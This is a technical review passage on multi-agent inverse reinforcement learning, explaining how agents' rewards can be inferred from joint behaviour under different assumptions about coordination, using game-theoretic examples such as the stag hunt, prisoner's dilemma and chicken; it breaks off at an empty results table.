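# Recovering agents' utilities from their joint behaviour when it is unknown whether they coordinate

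## Inferring utilities from the behaviour of several agents

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what each of several interacting agents wants from a record of their joint behaviour. The agents may be people, animals, firms or machines. Here, what an agent wants means only its utility, a number for how much it values an outcome. In tasks with many steps, utility accumulates step by step and is called a reward. Typical settings are road traffic, financial markets, networks of radars or drones, and human teams.

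As in the single-agent case, many rewards fit the same behaviour. With several agents, each agent's best action also depends on what the others are doing, and perhaps on whether they are working together. Inferring utilities from joint behaviour therefore requires some account of how the agents' choices are related, which the analyst lacks in many of these settings.

### One agent, many rewards

The usual model of a single agent is a Markov decision process. It has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning seeks a policy that maximizes the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$ for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement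 learning tries to infer the reward from the policy or from recorded trajectories.

The search has no unique answer, as Stuart Russell noted in 1998, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). The simplest example is a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. For less obvious cases, suppose an agent is in one of two places, A and B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other. Its discount factor is 0.5, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it ends a step in B. The table compares this reward with three alternatives.

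| | Original | Shaped | Tripled | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Best behaviour | go to B, stay | go to B, stay | go to B, stay | anything |
| How often a noisy agent picks the action ending in B | 73% | 73% | 95% | 50% |

The "shaped" column comes from potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this transformation as adding $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states. Here $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=4$. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The agent's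 choices therefore stay the same, even though its reward is now $-1$ for every step in the state where it chooses to remain.

Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any of the first three columns is enough to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment. But if the agent becomes more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the numbers in the table stay the same, the original reward still leads it to B. Under the shaped reward, its best plan is to stay in A, and to leave B at once if it starts there. The two rewards fit the recorded behaviour equally well but now imply different actions in both states, so a record of the agent under both discount factors would distinguish them. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, for agents with a particular kind of noise, demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine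 the reward up to an added constant.

Instead of picking one reward, an analyst can keep the whole collection that fits, the feasible reward set. For the two-place agent, write $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the rewards of staying in A and leaving it, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ for staying in B and leaving it. "Go to B and stay" is then optimal exactly when

$$2a_0 \le a_1 + b_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2b_0 \le 3b_1 - a_1 .$$

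Two inequalities do little to constrain four unknowns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale of the rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one. The constant reward still meets these requirements, so Kim and colleagues need further criteria to exclude it.

Noise in the agent's choices helps identify its reward. The last row of the table assumes an agent that picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and carrying on from there, and $\beta$ sets how closely the agent follows value (here $\beta = 1$). The agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more value, so the frequency of mistakes gives information about the size of the reward differences. Tripling the reward now changes the observed behaviour, and the constant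 reward no longer fits. Potential shaping still has no effect on behaviour. This all requires knowing $\beta$, since the original reward with $\beta=3$ produces the same 95% as the tripled reward with $\beta=1$.

For agents of this noisy kind, Cao and colleagues give the complete list of rewards that fit a policy. Choose any function $v(s)$ whatever, and

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

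produces exactly the observed policy, with $v$ as the agent's long-run value. The reason is a matter of counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state. For the two-place agent it is four unknowns, two observed frequencies and two degrees of freedom. Behaviour reveals how an agent ranks its options within a state but is silent on how much of that ranking comes from immediate reward and how much from the future.

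Researchers call a reward identifiable when unlimited observations would determine it up to stated transformations, such as shaping or adding a constant. These transformations depend on the kind of data. In the economic theory of choice under a budget, an agent picks its favourite affordable bundle, and any increasing transformation of its utility leads to the same choices. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, concludes that a single best estimate of such a utility is useless and that the analyst should estimate a set of utilities.

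### Several agents

With $n$ agents, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov game. In state $s$, all agents act simultaneously, each agent $i$ choosing an action $a_i$, which gives a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The next state follows the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, and each agent has its own reward function $R_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. Agent $i$ follows a policy $\pi_i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. The expected discounted reward of agent $i$ from state $s$ is $V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)$, which depends on all the policies, but agent $i$ controls only $\pi_i$. A game with a single step and no states is a normal-form game, which can be written as a payoff table.

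In such a game, as Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, optimality is not well defined. It becomes so once the others' policies stand still. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose transitions and rewards are averages over what the others do:

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}), \qquad \bar R_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}\mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

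The stag hunt, a standard game used as an illustration in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018), shows how this dependence affects inference. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose stag, each gets 2. A hunter who chooses hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $p$, choosing stag has an expected payoff of $2p$, so it is better than hare only when $p$ exceeds one half. A hunter who always chooses hare may prefer hare, or may value stag twice as much but expect the other hunter not to join in.

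An analyst can sometimes treat the other agents as part of the environment. Lin and colleagues suggest that in a stock market with many traders, the activities of the others roughly cancel out and look random to any one trader. This doesn't hold when a few traders dominate, because each must then take into account the strategies of the others, who are doing the same.

This circle is what a solution concept breaks. A solution concept is a rule that says which joint behaviour counts as rational for given utilities. Inverse methods run the rule backwards: they look for utilities that rationalise the observed behaviour, meaning utilities under which the behaviour satisfies the rule. The best-known rule is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy $\pi^*$ from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone:

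$$V_i^{(\pi_i^*,\,\pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^*)}(s) \qquad \text{for every agent } i,\text{ every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi_i .$$

The stag hunt has three Nash equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each chooses at random with probability one half. The definition gives no way to choose among them. It also makes strong assumptions about the agents. Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, judges Nash equilibrium ill-suited to human behaviour, partly because it assumes unwavering rationality and mutual knowledge, and finds more success with looser concepts.

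One of these is the quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced. Agents choose better actions more often, but not always, and each expects the others to behave in the same imperfect way. In its logit form for Markov games,

$$\pi_i^*(a_i\mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,\bar Q_i^*(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\!\big(\beta\,\bar Q_i^*(s,a_i')\big)},$$

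where $\bar Q_i^*(s,a_i)$ is the value to agent $i$ of action $a_i$, averaged over what the others do at equilibrium. This is the noisy single-agent rule again, with one such equation for every agent and all of them holding at once. As the noise vanishes, McKelvey and Palfrey show, the logit equilibria of a normal-form game approach Nash equilibria.

The inference relies on assuming the exponential form. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without a specific form for the noise, the concept can rationalise any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, so observed behaviour would reveal nothing about utilities. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*,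 also treat the quantal response equilibrium as unique for given rewards. In the stag hunt, it is unique only for $\beta$ up to 2. At $\beta = 4$ there are three equilibria, in which each hunter chooses stag about 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. Having several equilibria is a bigger problem for predicting behaviour than for inferring utilities, since the formula relates observed frequencies to payoff differences at whichever equilibrium the hunters have reached.

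### When the form of coordination is unknown

Each solution concept makes an assumption about how the agents' choices are related, and the inferred utilities depend on that assumption. Suppose two hunters take hare every day. An analyst who assumes a Nash equilibrium can infer that each prefers hare to hunting stag alone, but nothing about how much they would value a stag they caught together. An analyst who assumes that the hunters act as a team to maximise their combined payoff must conclude that two hares are worth at least as much to the pair as a shared stag. This is false for the payoffs above, where two hares are worth 2 to the pair and a shared stag is worth 4. Observing more days of the same behaviour would not show which analyst is right.

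In the general problem, the analyst sees the agents' joint behaviour but not their utilities or how, if at all, they coordinate. Lin and colleagues state that observers must know the solution concept in advance, because the players' actions do not reveal it. This is nearly true for a single unchanging game with unrestricted utilities, since constant utilities are enough to make any joint behaviour both a Nash equilibrium and a team optimum. Inferring more requires richer data or restrictions on the utilities. Researchers have either assumed a form of coordination, tested for one, or inferred it together with the utilities.

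By far the most common approach is to assume a form for the agents' joint behaviour. *DIML* (2026), a paper on inferring the rules of a game from its players' learning, describes multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning as inference "under specific solution concepts" and adds that many rewards can still rationalise the same equilibrium. Lin and colleagues develop separate methods for five such concepts, from full cooperation to adversarial play. More recent work tends to assume less. In *MA-UITD*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), each agent makes a logit response to a belief about what the others will do. Equilibrium is one possible choice of belief, but for estimation they match the belief to the recorded behaviour. They look for rewards compatible with the data and do not claim to recover the true ones. Applied to recordings of animals foraging together, the method yields different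 rewards for leaders and followers. It still assumes that every agent responds individually to its own reward, so it would describe two animals carrying out a joint plan as separate choosers.

Before recovering utilities, an analyst can test whether the agents' behaviour is consistent with coordination. Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022), in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network*, take the position of a target that intercepts the signals of several radars tracking it. They define coordination as Pareto efficiency, which means that no radar could do better without another doing worse, and check whether any set of utilities would make the recorded signals efficient. They reconstruct the utilities only if such a set exists. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, consider the reverse situation, in which a radar watches a group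 of drones. Some utilities will always make a single observation efficient, so the test can rule out coordination only when the same utilities must account for choices under several different constraints.

Villin and Dimitrakakis take the remaining course and make the link between the agents an unknown quantity. They start from the worry that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help others, to harm them or to manipulate them. In their model agent $i$ has an intrinsic reward $r_i$ and an altruism level $\lambda_i$, the weight it puts on the others' rewards relative to its own:

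$$R_i = r_i + \lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i},$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the other $n-1$ agents' intrinsic rewards at that step. At $\lambda_i = 0$ the agent is purely selfish. If every agent has $\lambda_i = n-1$, they all maximise the same total, and if every agent has $\lambda_i = -1$, the rewards sum to zero and the game is one of pure conflict. Full cooperation and outright opposition, which Lin and colleagues handle as separate problems, thus become points on one scale, and the data have to locate each agent on it. The price is a narrow form for the utilities. Each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action, and concern for others enters as a fixed weight that is the same towards everyone, so the data decide the strength and sign of the link while its shape stays an assumption.

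## Five meanings of coordination

In work on inferring utilities, "coordination" can mean that agents maximise a common total, reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, play an equilibrium, act on a shared signal, or care about each other's payoffs. All five contrast with independent self-interest, where each agent cares only about its own utility and chooses separately, based on what it expects the others to do.

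The prisoner's dilemma pulls most of these meanings apart. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Pareto-efficient? | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | yes | no |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 5 | yes | no |
| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 | yes | no |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | no | yes |

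Two self-interested players who choose independently will both defect. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so neither player needs to guess what the other will do. Now suppose an analyst who does not know the payoffs sees both players cooperate day after day.

### A common total

One explanation is that the players act as a team. In the cooperative problem that Lin and colleagues study, the agents choose the joint action $\mathbf a$ with the highest sum of payoffs:

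$$\sum_i R_i(s,\mathbf a)\;\ge\;\sum_i R_i(s,\mathbf a')\qquad\text{for every joint action } \mathbf a'.$$

Their example is a basketball team that tries to maximize its total points rather than any one player's. Members of such a team may sacrifice their own payoff, as each player in the dilemma does by passing up the 5. An analyst who assumes the players are a team correctly infers that mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. But the behaviour doesn't reveal how the players divide that total, since payoffs of 6 and 0 would fit as well as 3 and 3.

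A total also needs a common unit. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by ten changes none of that player's own choices, but it makes the pair's total 33 when both cooperate and 50 when only the second player does. Whether the pair is maximising its total therefore depends on how the analyst compares one player's utility with the other's.

### Pareto efficiency

Pareto efficiency does not require that comparison. A joint action $\mathbf a^*$ is Pareto-efficient if no feasible $\mathbf a$ satisfies $u_i(\mathbf a)\ge u_i(\mathbf a^*)$ for every agent $i$, with strict inequality for at least one. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten does not change which joint actions are efficient. The condition is also much weaker, since three of the four outcomes in the dilemma satisfy it, including the two in which one player exploits the other.

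Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, connect efficiency to a weighted sum,

$$\max_{\mathbf a}\;\sum_i \mu_i\,u_i(\mathbf a),\qquad \mu_i>0 .$$

Every solution of this problem is efficient. If the utilities are concave and the feasible options form a convex set, every efficient outcome also solves it for some weights, some of which may have to be zero. The weights are called Pareto weights, and Krishnamurthy interprets them as bargaining power. In the dilemma, if the first player has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, mutual cooperation is best for the pair when $w$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, the pair does best when the player with less weight cooperates and the other defects.

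Krishnamurthy's definition allows new weights at each observation, while Snow and Krishnamurthy write theirs with a single set. The difference matters, for example, when the two players take turns defecting alone. Each day's outcome is efficient, and weights that alternate from day to day explain it, but no fixed weights do, because one day requires $w\ge 0.6$ and the next $w\le 0.4$. Over two days, though, each player collects 5, when cooperating throughout would have given each of them 6.

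Snow and Krishnamurthy define coordination as efficiency because they have in mind agents with different goals under shared limits on power, bandwidth or detectability. For such agents they call efficiency "the weakest possible useful notion of collective optimality". It excludes waste without requiring the agents to agree on one utility. Economists reached the same condition by studying families. Empirical work had usually applied the theory of individual demand to whole households, as if several people had one set of preferences. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, wanted to assume as little as possible about how the members settle their conflicts, so they assumed only that the outcome is efficient.

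There are also reasons to expect families to be efficient. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty and Dynamics* treats marriage as a typical case of repeated interaction between the same players, which makes cooperation easier to support. It adds that efficient trade is much easier when both sides have the same information. These reasons apply well to a fleet of drones that share their sensor data, but poorly to strangers who meet once or to agents with something to hide from each other.

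### Equilibrium without agreement

Beyond independent self-interest, a Nash equilibrium requires only that each agent's expectations about the others be correct. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asks why they should be. Each player will play its part only if it believes that the other will, which he compares to "a plain old circular argument". The problem arises in the stag hunt, where two self-interested hunters with mismatched expectations can end up with one of them hunting the stag alone, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever the other player does.

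An analyst who assumes selfish Nash play and sees both players cooperate must conclude that neither would gain by defecting. The analyst therefore infers that each player values the outcome worth 3 at least as much as the outcome worth 5, when each actually prefers the latter.

Some researchers count equilibrium play itself as coordination. Lin and colleagues define a coordination equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which every player also gets its highest possible payoff in the game. Both hunters choosing stag is an example. The hunters remain selfish and work together only because each does best that way, whereas the team members may sacrifice something. The prisoner's dilemma has no coordination equilibrium, because each player's best outcome is the other's worst.

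Krishnamurthy offers two formulations of coordinated behaviour, Pareto efficiency and Nash play in a concave potential game. An exact potential game has a single function $V$ of the joint action that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. If $V$ is smooth and strictly concave, the game has one Nash equilibrium, at the maximum of $V$. Selfish players then behave as if they were jointly maximising $V$.

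That function need not measure anything good for the group. The prisoner's dilemma also has an exact potential. $V$ is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect, so it is highest at the only inefficient outcome. Krishnamurthy's tests concern quantities chosen under a budget rather than a two-by-two table, but the two ideas carry over. In this game, both players cooperating counts as coordinated only by the standard of efficiency, and both defecting only by the standard of the potential.

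In one of his examples, the equilibrium test is meant to detect malicious agents who position themselves around a field of sensors. Their utilities depend on each other's distances from the sensors and on avoiding detection. The harmless agents have no preferences about position and move at random. Passing the test is therefore evidence against random movement but not evidence of a plan, since malicious agents who each pursued their own interest at equilibrium would also pass.

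Efficiency faces a similar objection, because agents can reach an efficient outcome without any agreement. *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) describes Pareto optimality as the output of a cooperative game, a term that Lin and colleagues use for games in which the players agree on a joint strategy. But two selfish hunters who each expect the other to hunt stag also reach an efficient outcome, even if they have never spoken. Repetition can sustain efficiency without agreement even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, and defecting now is worth $5+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so cooperation is an equilibrium once the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least one half. So repetition, which makes efficiency plausible in a marriage, also makes it possible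 without a bargain. And when each agent's utility depends only on its own share of a common budget, agents who spend their shares separately also pass the efficiency test.

Nor does an agreement guarantee efficiency. Two hunters may shake hands on hunting hare.

### Concern for others

The players may also cooperate because each of them values the other's payoff. Write $a$ for a player's altruism level, as Villin and Dimitrakakis define it. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth $3+3a$ and defecting is worth $5+0\cdot a$, so cooperation is the best reply when

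$$3+3a\ge 5,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a\ge \tfrac23 .$$

(Since intrinsic rewards in their model do not depend on the others' actions, the players would have to collect their payoffs one step later, in a state that their joint action leads to. The thresholds stay the same.)

A player needs less altruism to cooperate with a defector. Cooperating is then worth $5a$ and defecting $1+a$, so the player cooperates once $a$ reaches one quarter. If both players have the same altruism level between one quarter and two thirds, each wants to cooperate with a defector and defect on a cooperator. The only equilibria without randomising are therefore the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. An analyst who saw one player exploit the other every day might not suspect that they cared about each other equally.

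When their altruism level is above two thirds, both players cooperate whatever they expect the other to do, and their behaviour looks the same as that of two selfish players keeping a promise to cooperate. Watching longer cannot distinguish agreement from altruism, but changing the payoffs might. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 5.5, mutual cooperation still has the highest total, so a team would keep cooperating. Players with an altruism level of 0.7 would stop, because $3+3(0.7)=5.1$ is less than 5.5.

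At an altruism level of 1, two players value every outcome by the sum of their payoffs, and in the prisoner's dilemma they behave like a team however large the temptation to defect. But they still choose separately, so in other games they may fail to maximise the total they both value. In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches to stag while the other hunts hare lowers the pair's total from 2 to 1. If each expects the other to hunt hare, both will, whereas a team that decided together would hunt the stag.

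### A shared signal

Sometimes coordination shows in the pattern of choices rather than in any single outcome. Suppose two agents choose between A and B every day. On half the days both choose A, and on the other half both choose B, so their choices always match. Two independent agents who each chose A half the time would match on only half the days.

Brandenburger (2007), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, points out that a coin both agents can see would produce this pattern if each chose A on heads and B on tails. He uses "coordination" only when players jointly choose what to do, and "correlation" when they choose separately after observing correlated signals. Many other authors use the words less strictly.

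Whether self-interested agents would follow such a signal depends on their payoffs. The relevant solution concept is the correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. In the modern version, a mediator draws a joint action from a probability distribution $p$ that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs:

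$$\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}} p(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ and all actions } a_i,\,b_i .$$

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, as the special case in which one agent's recommendation carries no information about another's. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) studies Markov games in which the mediator makes private recommendations in each state. It measures the mediator's distance from a correlated equilibrium as the most that any agent could gain by deviating from the recommendations.

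Private recommendations can support outcomes that no Nash equilibrium reaches. In Aumann's version of the game of chicken, each of two players yields or insists. If both yield, each gets 6. If only one insists, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, both get nothing. The mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only its own move. A player told to insist knows that the other will yield, and prefers 7 to 6. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so it gets 4 on average by obeying and 3.5 by insisting. Both therefore obey and average 5 each, compared with 4⅔ in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. The recommendations must stay private because a player who learned that both were about to yield would insist.

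In the prisoner's dilemma, a signal cannot make cooperation an equilibrium. A player told to cooperate gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. An analyst who assumes correlated equilibrium and sees both players cooperate makes the same mistake as one who assumes Nash play. Players could still base their actions on a shared coin flip, out of habit or because of a binding promise. Correlated play requires only that the agents' actions be statistically dependent, while correlated equilibrium also requires that following the signal serve each agent's own interest.

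By Aumann's main theorem, players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Their actions form one if they start from the same probabilities over all possible states of the world, and it is common knowledge that each of them maximises its expected utility given its private information. No one needs to design a signal or intend to coordinate, so correlated play can result from ordinary self-interest and overlapping information. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that in laboratory experiments with a mediator, a vast majority of subjects follow the recommendations. The experimenters know the payoffs and the signal, but still find it hard to establish which of several possible reasons the subjects have for doing so.

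### The hidden common cause

An outside analyst usually knows neither the agents' utilities nor whether they coordinate. Suppose two people sometimes go to the beach and sometimes to the cinema, but always to the same place as each other. They may be friends who want each other's company and use a signal to settle on a place. Or they may be strangers who both like the beach in the sun and the cinema in the rain. Without a record of the weather, the analyst cannot tell the two cases apart.

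The inferred utilities differ completely, because the friends value going to the same place while the strangers don't care where the other goes. This changes the predictions. If one of them has to go to the beach every day, a friend will always come along, but a stranger will still spend half the days at the cinema. Even a weather record may not show which explanation is right, since the friends could be using the weather, like a coin flip, to decide where to go.

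The common cause can lie in the players' past. In Aumann's example, two players may have gone to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may expect them to act alike without being able to guess how, and without suspecting collusion. Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008), in *Intrinsic correlation in games*, trace correlation to the players' beliefs about each other, which they treat as part of the game. The source of the correlation may not matter if the goal is only prediction. *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* treats the roles of players in team sports as a hidden variable and infers them from recorded play, which substantially improves its imitation of the players. The method works without assuming that the roles come from a plan or from habit.

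Can data ever exclude a hidden signal? For a single payoff table, Brandenburger shows that they cannot. Any pattern of joint behaviour is consistent with separate choices on correlated signals, because the analyst can always suppose that each player's signal simply names the action it is about to take. Richer games allow more. Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right, after each has privately tossed a coin, and the analyst sees both coins and finds the following:

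- When both coins land heads, they never play Up and Left.
- When Ann has tails and Bob heads, they never play Up and Right.
- When Ann has heads and Bob tails, they never play Down and Left.
- When both land tails, they sometimes play Up and Left.

No signal that is independent of the coins can explain this. Consider a day on which both coins land tails and they play Up and Left. Under that day's signal, Ann can play Up on tails, so Bob must play Left on heads, or they might produce the forbidden Up and Right. Bob can also play Left on tails, so Ann must play Up on heads. But then two heads under that signal would give Up and Left, which never happens. Brandenburger, who adapted the argument from quantum mechanics, concludes that some behaviour is irreducibly joint. The natural explanation is that Ann and Bob talked after seeing their coins. To use the argument, an analyst has to observe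 each agent's private information and be sure that it is independent of any hidden signal, which is hard with field data.

Economists face this problem when they estimate the payoffs of firms or people from their choices. The usual methods imply that the players' actions are independent once the analyst accounts for everything on record. In *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019) expect this to fail in most datasets. They distinguish hidden facts that affect payoffs, like the strangers' weather, from "sunspots", which affect only the players' beliefs about which equilibrium they are in. In one of their examples, students and a teacher each choose how hard to work, and each person's effort makes the others' effort more worthwhile. Two classes with identical students, teachers and resources may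 then settle into different equilibria because of some apparently innocuous characteristic.

An analyst's payoff estimates and predictions depend on whether they attribute the correlation to payoffs or to sunspots. Aguirregabiria and Mira prove that an analyst can separate the two if the players' private information is independent, some observable factor shifts one player's payoff without entering the others', and the hidden variable does not take too many values. With three players and two actions each, their main result allows the hidden variable at most two values. They assume that the players are at a non-cooperative equilibrium, so their method excludes the possibility that the players decided together.

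## Methods that assume how the agents coordinate

Like Aguirregabiria and Mira, most researchers who infer rewards in sequential games assume a form of coordination before they look at the data. Their methods differ in which form they assume, how they choose among the many rewards that fit the data, and how much the analyst must know beforehand. The early methods required small games with known rules and fully known policies, while the newest, from October 2026, requires only a fixed set of recordings of the agents' behaviour.

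### A central controller

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the problem of learning the rewards of several agents from their behaviour. One of their motivating examples is a human operator who monitors traffic intersections. Their method first infers a reward $R_i$ for each agent from behaviour that it takes to be uncoordinated. A single controller then chooses actions for all the agents so as to maximise a weighted sum of these rewards,

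$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\,R_i(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big].$$

This resembles the sum with Pareto weights, but here it describes what the controller should do from now on, not what the observed agents were doing.

Natarajan and colleagues used such a controller to run several traffic signals, and it significantly outperformed the expert. This is weak evidence about the inferred rewards, because a faithful copy of the expert would only have matched the expert's performance.

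Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021), in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, point out that this approach leaves out interaction between the agents. If the agents do take account of each other, the analyst will mistake the effects of this for preferences about their own actions. For example, if a traffic signal holds back cars because the next junction is jammed, an analyst who studies that signal in isolation will conclude that it values holding cars back for its own sake.

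### Five solution concepts

Lin and colleagues model how two agents interact when inferring their rewards. They assume the analyst knows the complete joint policy $\pi$, the transition probabilities and the solution concept. Let $Q_i(s,\mathbf a)$ be the value to agent $i$ if the agents take joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ afterwards, and let $Q_i(s,\pi)$ be its value if they follow $\pi$ from the start. With $\pi$ fixed, these values are linear in the rewards, so each solution concept becomes a list of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy in every state.

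The last column of the table applies each list to two hunters who always take hare, using the true payoffs of the stag hunt (2 each for a shared stag, 1 for a hare, 0 for hunting stag alone).

| Assumed concept | Constraint on the rewards | True for the hunters? |
|---|---|---|
| Total-value cooperation | $\sum_i Q_i(s,\pi)\ge\sum_i Q_i(s,\mathbf a)$ for every joint action | No, 2 is less than 4 |
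| Nash equilibrium | $Q_i(s,\pi)\ge Q_i(s,a_i,\pi_{-i})$ for each agent and action | Yes, 1 is more than 0 |
| Adversarial equilibrium | The Nash constraints, and $Q_i(s,\pi)\le Q_i(s,\pi_i,a_{-i})$ | Yes, a hare is worth 1 whatever the other does |
| Coordination equilibrium | The Nash constraints, and $Q_i(s,\pi)\ge Q_i(s,\mathbf a)$ for each agent and joint action | No, 1 is less than 2 |
| Correlated equilibrium | No agent gains by departing from its recommended action, with $Q_i$ as the payoff | Yes, as for Nash |

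In an adversarial equilibrium, no agent is worse off if the other changes its action. The hunters meet this condition even though they have no conflict of interest, because neither can reduce what the other gets from hunting hare. For the Nash and correlated variants, Lin and colleagues also assume that the agents play the equilibrium with the highest total value, which they call utilitarian. The hunters don't play that equilibrium, because hunting stag together is also an equilibrium and has twice the total value. So of the five full assumptions, only adversarial equilibrium holds for these hunters.

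Many rewards satisfy each list, so the method needs a way to choose. For the cooperative, adversarial and coordination variants, Lin and colleagues describe their prior guess at each agent's rewards $r_i$ by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. They return the most probable rewards that meet the constraints, which means minimising

$$\tfrac12\sum_i (r_i-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(r_i-\mu_i).$$

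In the cooperative variant, the constraints involve only the sum $r_1+r_2$, so the prior alone determines how that sum is divided between the agents. If the two covariances are equal, the method moves both agents' rewards away from the initial guess by the same amount.

No one has a list of linear conditions for being the *best* equilibrium. For the two utilitarian variants, Lin and colleagues therefore impose only the ordinary equilibrium constraints and solve a linear program that maximises

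$$\sum_s \Big[V(s)-\lambda\big(y(s)-V(s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the agents' total value under the observed policy, and $y(s)$ is at least the total they could reach by choosing the best joint action in state $s$ and then returning to that policy. The term in $\lambda$ favours rewards under which the agents are already close to a team's best choice. With this term alone, the program would set every reward to zero, since that makes the gap between $y(s)$ and $V(s)$ zero, so the program also favours a large $V$. A further penalty can keep most rewards at zero.

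Lin and colleagues tested the methods on two small grids, where two agents walk home and bounce back if they try to enter the same cell. They trained agents to play each solution concept, then inferred the rewards with the matching method and with two alternatives. One alternative, by Reddy and colleagues (2012), assumes a Nash equilibrium whatever the agents are doing. The other infers one agent's reward as if its partner were part of the environment. These are the errors on the first grid, where 0 is perfect:

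| How the agents played | Matching method | Nash-only method | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
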